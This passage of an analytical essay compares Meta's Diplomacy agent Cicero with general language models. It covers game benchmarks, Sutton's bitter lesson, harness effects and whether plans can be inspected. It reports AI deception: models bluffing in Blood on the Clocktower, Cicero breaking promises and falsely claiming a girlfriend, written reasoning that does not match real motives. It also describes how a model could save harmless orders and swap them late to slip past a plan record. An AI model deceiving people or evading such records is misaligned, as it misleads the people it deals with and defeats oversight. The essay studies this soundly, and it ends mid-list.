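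*The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win* (Patel, 2026) describes 386 games in which copies of one general model played the whole good team and copies of another played the whole evil team. The models themselves chose what to say and how to vote. GPT-6 Astra ranked first, about 430 Elo points ahead of Claude Opus 4.6, which was released seven months earlier. By the formula above, Astra should win about 92 per cent of games between the two.

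Astra's 430-point lead is too large to be an accident, but its exact size is uncertain. With ten models, for example, 386 games would allow only eight or nine for each pair, so the ratings would have to combine many indirect comparisons. Even if Astra had won 37 of 40 direct games, its true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 80 to 97 per cent, which corresponds to a lead of about 240 to 630 Elo points.

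Patel spent about $20,000 on the models, or about $52 per ranked game. That is at least four times the cost of a Diplomacy game in the earlier benchmark, but the models needed no archive of Clocktower games and no game-specific training. A specialised agent like Cicero would need both, and most Clocktower conversation is face to face and unrecorded.

One of Patel's games shows how the models deceive each other. Astra played the evil team against Opus 5.5, and the Demon claimed to be the Investigator, a good character who receives hints about who is evil. One of the Demon's teammates had a power that would keep working after he died, so he privately suggested that the Demon accuse him. The good team executed him, and a good player then used a power to confirm that he had been evil. The Demon became the most trusted player and stayed alive until the evil team won.

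A calculation with invented numbers shows why this worked. Suppose the good players initially think that there is a 60 per cent chance that the Investigator is genuine. A genuine Investigator accuses a player who turns out to be evil half the time, and an impostor accuses a teammate only 5 per cent of the time. After the accusation proves correct, the probability that the Investigator is genuine rises to

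(0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.05) = 94 per cent

If impostors sacrificed a teammate half the time, the same evidence would leave the probability at 60 per cent. The trick depends on the other players thinking it is rare. Mafia, another relative of Werewolf, has players who know the trick well enough to have a name for it, "bussing", so an experienced human group might be harder to fool than copies of Opus 5.5. No people played in the ranked games, so the results don't show how Astra would do against humans.

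In another game, Opus 5.5 played the evil team against Opus 4.6. The good team was about to execute the Demon, and one evil player had the power to take over as Demon if that happened. One of the good players was the Saint, whose execution would immediately lose the game for the good team. The evil player joined the vote against the Demon on the condition that, if the game continued, the village would execute the supposed Saint next, because he would be the last unexplained suspect. The Saint agreed. He expected the game to end with the Demon's death and did not know that someone else would take the Demon's place.

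To set this trap, the model had to plan at least two game days ahead and predict what the others would conclude from an event that had not happened yet. Patel argues that results like these show that models have improved at long-term coherence, coordination and strategic reasoning, but he also writes that the games show the limits of current models in planning and reasoning over long periods. Ratings based on games between models can hide these limits, because a plan that fails halfway may still win if the opponents plan no better.

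Blood on the Clocktower appears to have no strong specialised agent, so general models lead by default. They might also win a direct comparison, since the game is played mostly through conversation and they are good with language. But a specialised program could help by tracking which combinations of roles fit everything the players have claimed. A general model could write such a program or call it as a tool, and handle the conversation itself.

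## What the comparison says about the bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argued in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" that general methods that use more computation eventually outperform methods built on human knowledge. People often use this argument to justify building ever larger language models. Cicero is a less clear example of it than it first appears. Its team put a great deal of knowledge about Diplomacy into the agent, and within three years general models were playing the game from a prompt. But much of Cicero was already the kind of system Sutton recommends, and success in Diplomacy, unlike in his examples, depends on other people's habits.

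### Sutton's argument

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, reasons from the history of the field:

1. Computation gets exponentially cheaper, so far more of it becomes available within slightly more time than a typical research project takes.
2. Researchers nevertheless work as if the amount were fixed. They improve their systems by building in what people know about the task, and this helps in the short term.
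3. Built-in knowledge eventually stops helping. It can also hold a system back, because it takes up researchers' time and makes the method too complicated to benefit from more computation.
4. Methods that do benefit from more computation keep improving and win in the end. Sutton names two that seem to have no limit, search and learning.

He concludes that researchers should build in only general methods of discovery and let the system find out the rest.

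In chess, the program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search, while most computer-chess researchers had been trying to use human understanding of the game. Go followed the same course about 20 years later. Early Go programs used human knowledge to avoid searching, and the breakthrough came from large-scale search combined with self-play, which taught the program to judge positions. Sutton's other examples are computer vision and speech recognition. In speech recognition, statistical methods trained on large amounts of data beat systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract.

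### Sorting Cicero's parts

Cicero contains both kinds of method. Sutton has not classified its parts himself, but his essay suggests roughly this division:

| Part of Cicero | Likely class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play that trains the network judging positions | General | Learning that improves with computation |
| The planner's search for strong moves | General | Search |
| Imitation of human moves and messages | Disputed | Learning, but from records of what people did |
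| Separate planning with each of the six other players | Human knowledge | People decided how to represent the other players |
| Intent labels | Human knowledge | People decided that a message stands for a set of moves |
| Message filters and hand-written rules | Human knowledge | People listed the mistakes to catch |

Sutton's essay argues against the separate planning almost by name, because it lists "multiple agents" among the ideas that researchers should stop building in. It is less clear whether the argument applies to imitation. The speech recognisers he praised in 2019 also learned from recordings of people, which suggests that learning from human data counts as learning, though he has since taken a stricter view.

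Cicero won its games against people through its choice of moves rather than its messages, which suggests that its general parts contributed most to its success. Most of the hand-built parts existed to make a small language model talk sensibly. Noam Brown, who helped build Cicero before joining OpenAI and winning the 2025 World Diplomacy Championship, agrees that the language model held the system back. In Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, an interview from June 2025, he recalls that Cicero sometimes denied having written a message that the other player could still see in the chat. People assumed that their opponent was tired, drunk or teasing them.

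A much larger language model would probably make many of the filters unnecessary, as Sutton's argument implies, but that argument gives no reason to expect a larger model to replace the search and self-play.

### Why self-play is enough for two players but not for seven

Chess and Go are two-player zero-sum games. An equilibrium in such a game is a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. There may be several equilibria, but it doesn't matter which one a program finds. Suppose that (x, y) and (x′, y′) are both equilibria, and that u is the first player's expected score, which the second player tries to keep low. Then

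u(x, y) ≤ u(x, y′) ≤ u(x′, y′) ≤ u(x′, y) ≤ u(x, y)

The first inequality holds because y is the second player's best answer to x, so switching to y′ cannot lower the score. The second holds because x′ is the first player's best answer to y′. The last two repeat this reasoning with the pairs exchanged. Since the chain starts and ends with the same number, all the scores in it are equal. A program that learned x through self-play therefore scores the same against an opponent who learned y′ elsewhere as it does against y.

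This guarantee protects a player from losing but doesn't maximise winnings. Brown points out that an equilibrium strategy in two-player poker wins less money from a weak opponent than a strategy designed to exploit that opponent's mistakes.

When players can gain by cooperating, the argument fails. Suppose France and England both want the German army out of Holland and cannot talk. One of them has to attack while the other supports:

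| | England attacks Holland | England supports a French attack |
|---|---|---|
| France attacks Holland | Standoff, and Germany keeps Holland | France takes Holland |
| France supports an English attack | England takes Holland | Nobody attacks |

If France and England are both satisfied as long as Germany loses Holland, "France attacks" and "England attacks" are both equilibria. Copies of one program that train together will settle on one of them and succeed every time. But a program that learned "England attacks" will succeed only one time in ten with people who follow "France attacks" nine times out of ten. More training against its own copies would not help, because it already plays perfectly with them.

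Language is the extreme case. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* points out that an agent that learned to communicate only with copies of itself would almost certainly not invent English.

Self-play without human data achieved superhuman results in six-player poker, so the number of players is not itself the obstacle. Bakhtin and colleagues suggest that it may have worked there because poker gives players few chances to cooperate.

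### Training from scratch in 2021

*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* tested this with DORA, an agent that started with random networks and saw no human games. At each turn, DORA shortlisted orders for every player, calculated an approximate equilibrium among them, played it, and trained its networks on the result. Good orders are so rare among the possible combinations that a network may never find them by chance. In one position from the paper, only two sets of orders would save Austria from a strong French position, and choosing at random would find one about once in a million tries. DORA therefore also tried small changes to orders it already rated highly, for units close together on the map.

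The developers compared versions of DORA in a two-player game between France and Austria, and two of the comparisons bear on Sutton's claim. Earlier Diplomacy networks had the map's borders built into them. Replacing that design with a general-purpose one, which had a fifth as many parameters, raised the rating from 898 to 1,041 Elo. That gap means winning about 70 per cent of the points, which supports Sutton. The search for new orders is evidence against his claim. Random changes brought the rating to 956, while changes to neighbouring units, based on the human idea that nearby units matter to each other, brought it to 1,023.

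DORA then played 26 games of the two-player version against leading human players, who could practise against it first. It won all 13 games as Austria and averaged 73 per cent as France, the harder side. Its overall score, corrected for luck, was 78 per cent. With unlimited computation, self-play would have made DORA unbeatable, but it was still far from that point. A program trained specifically to exploit it won about 90 per cent of the time.

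With seven players the results were very different. Each row in this table gives one agent's average score against six copies of another, where 14.3 per cent is par:

| Lone agent | Against six SearchBots | Against six DORAs | Against six human-initialised agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| SearchBot (imitation of people, plus search) | – | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| DORA (no human data) | 11.0% | – | 2.2% |
| Human-initialised agent (self-play, starting from human games) | 36.3% | 3.2% | – |

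DORA scored below par when it played among agents that had learned from people, though those agents were almost helpless when every other player was DORA. The clearest evidence that convention explains this comes from a second DORA, which the researchers trained in the same way with a different random seed. The two versions were about equally strong, but each scored only 3 to 8 per cent against six copies of the other because it could not work with their habits.

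### Training with a human anchor in 2022

The following year Meta's team kept the self-play but added the penalty for straying from human habits that Cicero also uses. They called the resulting agents Diplodocus. Diplodocus-High trained with the stronger penalties and so stayed closer to human play than Diplodocus-Low. The team also trained BRBot, which learned the best response to a network that imitates people. These agents and DORA each played 50 no-press games with six people at the table, who knew that one opponent was a machine but not which. The team had first tested them in games among a mixed group of agents:

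| Agent | Score among other agents | Score among people | Rank among 43 regular players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 28% | 27% ± 4 | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 29% | 26% ± 4 | 3 |
| BRBot | 18% | 23% ± 4 | 6 |
| DORA | 13% | 13% ± 3 | 32 |

The margins are one standard error. The 14-point gap between Diplodocus-High and DORA is nearly three times its standard error, so it is probably real. The 4-point gap between Diplodocus-High and BRBot could easily be chance, as *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* acknowledges. A contractor's mistake also ended roughly the first 80 games earlier than planned. Three expert players judged the agents' moves without knowing which agent made them, and each picked a Diplodocus agent as the strongest and as the one they would most like to work with.

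DORA scored 13 per cent in games with people, which is about average and respectable for an agent that had never seen a human game. But it came 32nd with seven players, although the same method had beaten leading players in the two-player version. More computation would probably not have closed the gap. As training went on, agents without the penalty for departing from human play became worse at predicting human moves, while Diplodocus-High grew stronger and kept predicting them well.

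Human knowledge of chess is mostly advice on how to play, and a program can find better advice by itself. Human games of Diplomacy also contain facts about the other players that a program cannot learn from self-play. Speech recognition, another of Sutton's examples, is therefore a closer parallel to Diplomacy than chess is. A speech recogniser has to learn how people talk, and the methods that won did so from recordings of people talking.

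### Do general models confirm the lesson?

The simplest reading of Cicero's story is that general models have made specialised agents like it obsolete. A prompted model works without most of Cicero's game-specific engineering, and what remains has moved into the harness. Brown told Latent Space that much of what developers build around models will be "washed away by scale". For example, he said, before reasoning models, developers built elaborate systems that called GPT-4o many times to produce something like reasoning. Reasoning models then did better when given the plain question, and the extra structure often made them worse. He advises developers not to spend six months on something that the next model may make useless.

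Nobody has shown, in games against people, that general models play as well as the specialised agents they replaced. This reading assumes they do. Brown said in 2025 that he had not tried OpenAI's reasoning models on Diplomacy and understood that models did not do very well at it. The prompted language model in *DipLLM* played poorly until its developers fine-tuned it.

The reading also confuses general methods with general models. Sutton's claim is about methods, and a general method can produce a very narrow system. DORA learned by self-play and search, as Sutton recommends, but could only play Diplomacy. Pluto, the StarCraft agent that GPT-6 Astra's hand-written program could not beat, is a specialised agent of the same kind. Its learned play beat the rules that the general model had written, as Sutton would expect.

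Sutton does not accept that language models clearly vindicate him. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 podcast interview, Patel reminded him that people use his essay to justify scaling up language models. Sutton replied that they do use massive computation, but are also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". He expects them to run out of human data and then lose to systems that learn from their own experience, which would make them another example of the bitter lesson.

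His deeper objection is that a language model learns what a person wrote in a given situation, but nothing in that training defines whether it was the right thing to write. In reinforcement learning, the reward defines what is right. Patel answered that developers now also train language models towards goals, and that one such model had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton thinks mathematics is a special case, because a system can compute the consequences of its assumptions but has to learn about the world by seeing what happens.

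Diplomacy's rules are exact, so a program can calculate what any set of orders will do, but it can learn how people will behave only by observing them. The no-press experiments fit Sutton's distinction well, since self-play worked for calculating the effects of orders but failed to predict human behaviour.

They fit less well with Sutton's advice on what to do about it. Patel proposed starting with a model trained on human data and then letting it learn from experience. Sutton replied that researchers could always have done this, and that in practice it "has always turned out to be bad" because they become attached to the human knowledge. In no-press Diplomacy, human data helped in every direct comparison with human-like opponents, but how much it helped depended on how the developers used it. An agent that started from human games and then trained freely scored 15 per cent among the mixed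 group of agents, against 13 for DORA. It had lost most of the benefit of the human start. Freezing the part of the network that proposes orders raised the score to 20 per cent, and a penalty that applied throughout training raised it to 28 or 29.

Sutton could fairly object that self-play is the wrong kind of experience here, and in principle an agent that learned by playing people would pick up their conventions directly. But each fast game with negotiation takes six people up to two hours, and self-play agents train on far more games than people could play with them. An archive of past games is the practical substitute, and a language model's training text is a much larger archive, covering human conversation in general. A model that has learned human habits from that text has an advantage in a game that depends on other people's expectations. Its remaining handicap, which Sutton stresses,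 is that it doesn't go on learning. In the harness by Duffy and colleagues, a model can record a betrayal in its diary and act on it next turn, but its weights stay the same, so it will be just as trusting in the next game.

### Planning in a general form

Brown's account combines the two readings. He says that in poker, Hanabi and Diplomacy, having a program search before it acted improved its play as much as making the model 1,000 to 100,000 times larger. Each program's search method worked for only one game, so the open problem was how to get the same gain with a general method.

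Brown (2026), in *RL for LLMs*, a lecture at Stanford, traces the route from game programs to reasoning models. In 2015 his group's poker program lost to four professionals by 9.1 big blinds per 100 hands over 80,000 hands. The program that beat professionals in 2017 planned far more during play. AlphaGo Zero was superhuman at Go only when it searched during the game. For language models, the first gains came from asking them to write out their reasoning and from taking the most common of many answers. Taking the most common answer raised one model's score on a mathematics test from 33.6 to 50.3 per cent, but the score stopped improving before the number of answers reached 100. Reasoning models, which learn by reinforcement to think at length, went much further. According to Brown, OpenAI's o1 worked for seconds, o3 for minutes and the company's Olympiad model for hours. Sequoia Capital's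 *OpenAI's IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* attributes the Olympiad model to general-purpose reinforcement learning, without formal verification tools. Brown ends his lecture with Sutton's sentence about search and learning.

On this view, general models do the work of Cicero's planner in another form. Brown also used to think that a program had to represent other players explicitly, as Cicero does, which is the part of its design that conflicts most directly with Sutton's essay. He now thinks that sufficiently capable models develop an understanding of other agents' motives by themselves.

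The Diplomacy evidence for this is mixed. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, did best in the benchmark by Duffy and colleagues, and its lead over Kimi-K2 was clearer without negotiation, as one would expect if reasoning can replace a planner. But with negotiation, Kimi-K2 and Llama 4 Maverick, which were not trained in long reasoning, came within the margin of error of o3. *DipLLM* does not clearly support either side, because it beat Cicero without searching during play but was trained on values that a search algorithm had calculated.

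Such comparisons also need a stated limit on cost and time. Stanford's *Appendix B. Guest Lecture*, written notes on Brown's talk, recommends considering a reasoning system's accuracy alongside its cost, running time and number of attempts. A model that needs an hour per turn to beat Cicero would be unusable in a league with five-minute turns.

Go programs learned first from human games, then improved through search, and finally became superhuman through self-play. Language models have been through the first two stages, but Brown does not expect self-play to make them superhuman too. He warns that it works for Go because Go has two players with no shared interests, and that elsewhere it leads to strange behaviour, as it did with DORA.

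### Harnesses and ARC-AGI-3

If scale will replace the harness that developers build around a model, the harness should matter less as models improve. The best recent test of this is ARC-AGI-3, which is a set of small, unfamiliar game-like environments rather than a negotiation game. They come without instructions, so a player has to work out both the rules and the goal. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs ARC-AGI-3, tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and a model using it remembers only the notes it chooses to write down. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI built for its own model. These features keep Astra's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compress long conversations.

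ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter. These two runs used different amounts of reasoning, but the gap is nearly as large when the setting is the same:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
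| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The amount of reasoning hardly affected the score with the Provider Adapter, but changed it by up to 45 points with the Standard harness, where more reasoning did not consistently raise or lower the score. The Provider Adapter also cost less at every setting. In the games that Astra solved both ways, it used 49 per cent fewer tokens (the units of text a model processes) with the Provider Adapter, plausibly because a model that loses its earlier reasoning has to work things out again.

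This is hard to reconcile with Brown's remark in 2025 that "the ideal harness is no harness". Adding software around one of the strongest models of 2026 raised its score by 36 points at the same reasoning setting. But the software contains no advice about the games, so it isn't human knowledge in Sutton's sense. It gives the model a better memory, which would be just as useful for other long tasks. Duffy and colleagues' prompts, which tell a model that holding its units never wins, are much closer to what Sutton warns against. ARC Prize also tested Astra in a setup where it could run code, and Astra wrote its own tools for each game, including a maze solver and a program that tracked moving patrols. A model that can do this needs fewer tools from its developers.

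The result matters for Diplomacy because the harness by Duffy and colleagues works more like the Standard one. It keeps a model's diary notes from earlier turns but not the reasoning behind them. Scores from such a harness may therefore understate what a current model could do, especially over a long game. The size of this effect in Diplomacy is unknown, since the ARC environments are deterministic and contain no other players to persuade. Rerunning the Diplomacy benchmark with the same model and prompts, once with each kind of memory, would measure it.

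## Whether a narrow agent is easier to inspect and to trust

Someone might choose Cicero over a general model that plays equally well, because people can check Cicero's promises against its plans. Cicero's planner chooses orders before the language model writes a message, and the program can save every plan. A prompted general model also writes down what it intends to do, but the harness doesn't require its orders to match.

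### Three records of one promise

The planner holds only one set of orders for Cicero itself at any moment. Bakhtin and colleagues designed it this way so that Cicero's messages would match its moves. Cicero revises these orders during the negotiation and plays the latest version.

An observer can therefore compare the orders Cicero planned when it made a promise, the promise itself and the orders it finally played. The comparison separates cases that look the same to the player on the receiving end:

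| Did the message fit the plan at the time? | Did the final orders fit the message? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Cicero kept its promise |
| Yes | No | Cicero changed its plan after promising |
| No | No | The message was false when Cicero sent it |
| No | Yes | The message was false at first, but a later plan made it true |

Here is an invented exchange that uses Cicero's real rule for choosing its own orders. Cicero plays England in the Holland position. It can support the French army's move from Belgium into Holland, or attack Belgium itself. It picks the orders with the highest value of

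u + 0.003 · log τ

where u is Cicero's expected score and τ is the probability that the imitation network gives to those orders after reading the conversation. The second term rewards orders that fit what Cicero has said.

Suppose that supporting a French attack raises England's expected score by 0.01 if France attacks and leaves it unchanged if France stays at home. Attacking Belgium raises the score by 0.03 if the French army there is trying to leave and lowers it by 0.01 if the army stays to defend. Suppose also that the imitation network at first assigns support twice the probability of an attack on Belgium, and 18 times the probability once England has promised support.

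| | Chance that France advances | Value of supporting | Value of attacking | Consistency bonus for supporting | Planned orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before Cicero writes | 30% | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.002 | Support France |
| After France replies | 90% | 0.009 | 0.026 | 0.009 | Attack Belgium |

Cicero first plans to support France and, in line with that plan, writes that its North Sea fleet will support the army in Belgium into Holland. France thanks it and answers that the army is on its way, so Cicero recalculates. Its promise has made a French advance likely, which makes attacking Belgium worthwhile. Attacking is now worth 0.017 more than supporting, and the consistency bonus is only 0.009, so Cicero attacks and France loses Belgium.

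The saved plans show that the promise was sincere when Cicero made it and that the plan changed after France's reply. Cicero would probably not have warned France. One filter should block a repeat of the promise, because it would contradict the new plan, and another should block any message that revealed the attack. An opponent who knew this could ask for confirmation just before the deadline and treat a vague answer as a warning.

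The developers could also change the outcome by raising one number from 0.003 to 0.006. The consistency bonus would then be 0.0173, and Cicero would keep its word. It still would not be reliable in general, because the imitation network predicts what people would do after such a conversation, and people sometimes break promises.

A real position in the paper by Bakhtin and colleagues shows the planner reacting to messages in this way, though without a broken promise. Cicero, playing France, has offered England an end to their war, and the team tried three replies:

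- England agrees if Cicero's fleet goes back to the North Atlantic. Cicero puts the chance that England withdraws at 85 per cent, and pulls its own fleet back.
- England refuses because it can't trust France. Cicero puts the chance of an English attack at about 90 per cent and attacks Edinburgh.
- England agrees on condition that France also moves its units out of Kiel and Holland. Cicero pulls back the fleet but keeps its armies on the coast, because leaving would expose it too much.

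In each case an observer can read the forecast and the plan that followed from it.

### What the saved plans leave out

The plans contain numbers without the reasons behind them. In the invented exchange, the figures 0.026 and 0.009 would come from a neural network that takes 81 map locations as input and outputs an expected score for each of the seven players. An engineer could move a unit and see how the scores change, but the network contains no explanation of why Belgium is worth more than French goodwill. The network that forecasts France's orders is just as opaque.

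Cicero's plans for later turns are weaker evidence than its plan for the current one, because the planner evaluates only the current turn and an imitation network predicts the moves after that. A promise about next spring may therefore match the intent even though the planner never evaluated whether keeping it would help Cicero.

The language model also has a great deal of freedom, because an intent lists orders and doesn't determine the reasons, questions or claims about other players in Cicero's messages. If Cicero told France that it was helping because Germany had grown too strong, the saved plan would contain nothing to check that reason against. Bakhtin and colleagues found that the language model was poor at explaining the reasoning behind complicated orders, so they trained a filter on faulty justifications.

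The language model sometimes writes messages that contradict its intent outright. In five games that an early version played against people, annotators found 20 such messages out of 1,013. The filter for these contradictions misses about a third of them, so if the final version wrote them at the same rate, just under 1 per cent of the messages it sent would contradict its plan, or about one per game.

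Jonathan May, one of the researchers who tested Cicero with Wongkamjan, is much harsher. In USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024), he calls what Cicero says over a game "garbage" and "not reflective of what it's actually doing". This seems to conflict with Meta's tests, in which experts judged that 93 per cent of messages fitted the plan before any filtering. But the experts compared single messages with Cicero's plan at the time, while May was describing whole games, in which plans change and earlier statements go out of date. Comparing every message in a set of games with its saved intent would show how much of the mismatch comes from bad messages and how much from changes of plan.

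### The dispute over Cicero's honesty

Bakhtin and colleagues write that controlling the messages through the planner made Cicero "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Meta's *AI GAMEPLAY*, a page about the project, presents honesty as one of Cicero's tactics. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, a survey of systems that have learned to deceive, dispute this. They went through transcripts of Cicero's games and reported several kinds of counter-example:

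- Playing France, Cicero agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there, and reported back to Germany once England believed it.
- Again as France, it agreed with England to keep an area demilitarised and soon afterwards proposed to Germany that they attack England.
- As Austria, it broke a non-aggression agreement with Russia. When the Russian player asked why, it answered that it had expected Russia to betray it first.
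- After a technical failure had taken it offline for ten minutes, it told another player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

In a Reddit question session in December 2022, Meta's team, posting as MetaAI_Official, said that Cicero may change its mind about its moves and so not follow through, but that it does not intentionally lie to mislead opponents. The team added that the best players rarely lie, because lying destroys trust. A later essay on the forum LessWrong, *we need to talk about cicero*, calls this the "strategic flexibility" framing.

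The two sides define deception differently. Meta counts a message as deceptive if it contradicts the moves Cicero plans when sending it. Park and colleagues count any systematic creation of false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth, whatever the system "intended". The promise in the Holland exchange was not deceptive by Meta's definition, but a pattern of such promises would be deceptive by Park and colleagues' definition. Conditioning messages on a plan makes them sincere when sent, but other players still can't be sure what Cicero will do five minutes later.

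The four cases differ in how much they damage Meta's claim. A change of plan could explain the broken demilitarised zone and the attack on Russia. Cicero's explanation to Russia may be accurate, since its planner does forecast betrayals, but the language model wrote the explanation and only the saved forecasts could confirm it. The claim about a girlfriend is false, no intent covers statements about personal life, and the list of banned phrases evidently missed this one.

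The North Sea case is the most serious. Park and colleagues argue that Cicero can't have changed its plan after reassuring England, because it had already agreed on the attack with Germany. That is good evidence, but an intent contains only definite orders and can't represent a conditional promise such as "I will defend you if someone attacks". If Cicero planned to attack on a later turn, both messages could have been consistent with its orders for the current turn. Checking this would require the saved intents as well as the transcripts. Either way, England was misled, and Cicero won the game with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up.

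Park and colleagues are less accurate about how Meta tried to make Cicero honest. They write that the team trained it on a "truthful" subset of the data, but the team used that subset for the network that labels messages with intents. The language model learned from nearly all 12.9 million messages, including the lies. The labels encourage sincerity. When a human player falsely promised support, the labelling network would usually have attached the intent "support", because it judged the message by its content. The language model therefore learned to promise support when the plan was to give it.

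Wongkamjan and colleagues found Cicero less deceptive and less persuasive than its human opponents. But calling it "largely honest" encourages people to rely on its promises, and its design does not justify that reliance.

### What a general model writes down

The general models in the harness by Duffy and colleagues write out their reasoning and keep private diaries, so in some respects they leave a fuller record than Cicero. Cicero states reasons for breaking a promise only in messages to its opponents. A general model may write that it intends to betray France because France has left Belgium empty, and anyone can read that without special tools.

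The written reasons may not be the real ones. Park and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which a language model had to say who had committed a crime. The model gave an elaborate explanation for its choice, but measurements showed that it had picked suspects by race. Cicero's software plays the last plan, so the plan determines the orders, but a general model's diary is just added to its next prompt, and the model may follow or ignore it. In September 2026 OpenAI said that the reasoning of its model GPT-6 Astra had become harder to monitor.

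Researchers could measure how much a diary matters by editing it. Suppose a model playing England has written that it will support France. They could change the entry to say that it will attack Belgium, keep everything else the same, and ask for orders 50 times with each version. If the model attacks Belgium much more often after the edit, the diary has at least some influence on its moves. If the rate doesn't change, the entry isn't driving them. The test takes little compute because it replays a single turn. It would be most useful for the broken promises described earlier, where the diary is the best available evidence of whether the model meant to keep its word.

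### Tracking a model through training

Reading diaries one at a time is impractical when a model plays thousands of games during training. Yan, Yu and colleagues tried to automate the reading in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-235B, an open language model, to play full-press Diplomacy, at a cost of about $30,000. The model earned one point for each supply centre it gained, lost one for each it gave up, and earned 0.02 for each message it sent during movement turns. It improved in only one of two training runs, which together produced 6,400 game transcripts.

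Their main tool was a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network that translates a language model's internal activity, the list of numbers x that the model computes while reading a piece of text, into a much longer list z:

z = ReLU(W · x + b)

W and b are learned, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Training pushes most entries of z to zero while still allowing x to be rebuilt from z. The remaining entries, called features, often correspond to something a person can recognise, such as references to Napoleon.

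Yan and colleagues had Google's Gemma 3 read the transcripts of Qwen, the model that was playing, and recorded which of Gemma's 262,000 features became active. They then looked for features that grew more or less common during training, and had a language model group related ones. The method therefore labels what Qwen wrote without examining Qwen's internal activity. It can show that a behaviour became more frequent, but not whether the written reasoning caused the moves.

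As a comparison, they also had language models summarise the games and propose how the player's behaviour had changed. Three people who had built the training environment rated the resulting hypotheses. Language models acting as judges then tested them by reading two short extracts, one from early and one from late in training, and deciding which was later, with and without the hypothesis to guide them:

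| Source of the hypotheses | Rated helpful | Rated easy to apply | Improved the judges' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries by language models | 90% | 86% | 3 of 14 |
| Groups of features | 85% | 83% | 26 of 29 |
| Single features | 63% | 72% | 9 of 20 |

The experts rated the summaries highest, but the summaries did worst in the test. Anyone who judges a model by reading its transcripts could be misled in the same way, because an account of its behaviour can be convincing without helping to predict anything.

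Thirty-two people then did the same task with 18 of the hypotheses. Without help they were right 48 per cent of the time, which is no better than guessing. Eight hypotheses raised their accuracy and ten lowered it:

| Hypothesis about what changed in training | Accuracy with the hypothesis |
|---|---|
| More talk of "my territory" and "your domain" | 100% |
| More hostility towards Germany | 89% |
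| More imperial role-play, with royal titles | 83% |
| More ultimatums | 80% |
| More diplomatic deception | 25% |
| More willingness to take risks | 22% |
| More use of foreign languages | 20% |

The study collected 277 answers, about 15 per hypothesis before separating those given with help from those given without, so the individual percentages are rough.

The tests with human readers did not support the hypothesis that matters most for trust, that training made the model more deceptive. A similar hypothesis, that the model proposed pacts while secretly planning to attack the same powers, did not significantly help the language-model judges either (p = 0.65). These results do not show that deception stayed constant, because the extracts were only 250 tokens long, roughly a paragraph or two, and a reader usually needs both the promise and the later orders to recognise a lie. Yan and colleagues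 accept that short extracts put such broad hypotheses at a disadvantage.

The method was more useful for finding faults in the training. In the failed run, the model never learned to use the command that ends a phase of the game. The features showed the difference from the successful run at the sixth batch of games, three batches before the scores did. In the successful run, the model began to send duplicate messages, unsurprisingly, since each message earned a reward, but it also began to write duplicate diary entries, which earned nothing. Training can evidently change what a model writes in its diary for reasons unrelated to its plans, which makes the diary a less reliable record of those plans.

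Yan and colleagues put ten of the hypotheses, with examples, into the prompt of a Qwen3 model that had not trained on Diplomacy. Its average score as France rose from 38.2 to 43.65, with a reported t of 2.91 and p of 0.006. They describe ten games with each prompt, but their figures give that t only if there were 20. With ten, t would be about 2.06 and p just above 0.05. The gain is plausible but less certain than the reported p-value suggests. It shows that the behaviours help a model to score, but not why a model adopts them.

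### Where Cicero's advantage comes from

Cicero is easier to inspect than a prompted model mainly because its orders come from a separate planner. A system does not have to be narrow to use this design.

Other narrow agents lack a separate plan that can be inspected. Pluto, the StarCraft: Brood War agent that GPT-6 Astra's bot could not beat, plays with a single neural network that learned by self-play. *DipLLM* played most of its matches by giving its first answer without search. If Meta had trained one network to read the board and the conversation and produce both messages and orders, the result would have been as specialised as Cicero, but nobody could have compared its promises with a plan.

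A general model could also work with a planner. The harness could prompt the model for its orders before negotiation starts and save them. It could then include the saved orders in the prompt for every message and request an update after every reply. A second model could check each message against the saved orders, and the software could submit the last saved orders automatically. This would produce the same three records that Cicero produces.

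The record would be somewhat weaker if the general model did the planning itself, because a capable model could save harmless orders while it negotiated and replace them at the end. The record would at least show the late switch, and a model that did this often would stand out. A separate planner like Cicero's would prevent this by choosing the orders, leaving the general model only to write the messages. The model could still mislead people about anything the orders don't cover, as Cicero did when it claimed to have a girlfriend.

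*Should I Trust You?* (2025) takes the network that Cicero uses to value positions and uses it outside Cicero, to flag other players' proposals that are likely to be deceptive. In the Holland example, such a check could compare what France would lose if England broke its promise with what England would gain. The same check would work on an offer from a person, from Cicero or from a general model, because it examines only the proposal and the board.

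## What risks a general agent's breadth adds

Cicero is easier to check because it saves its plans, but a developer could build the same kind of record around a general model. Cicero can only play Diplomacy, and that limit is harder to copy because a general model keeps all its other abilities while it plays.

### Why Cicero's failures stay in the game

The argument for narrow agents has five steps:

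1. A program can affect the world only through outputs that people or other programs act on.
2. Cicero produces only orders and messages. The game software carries out the orders, and the other six players read the messages.
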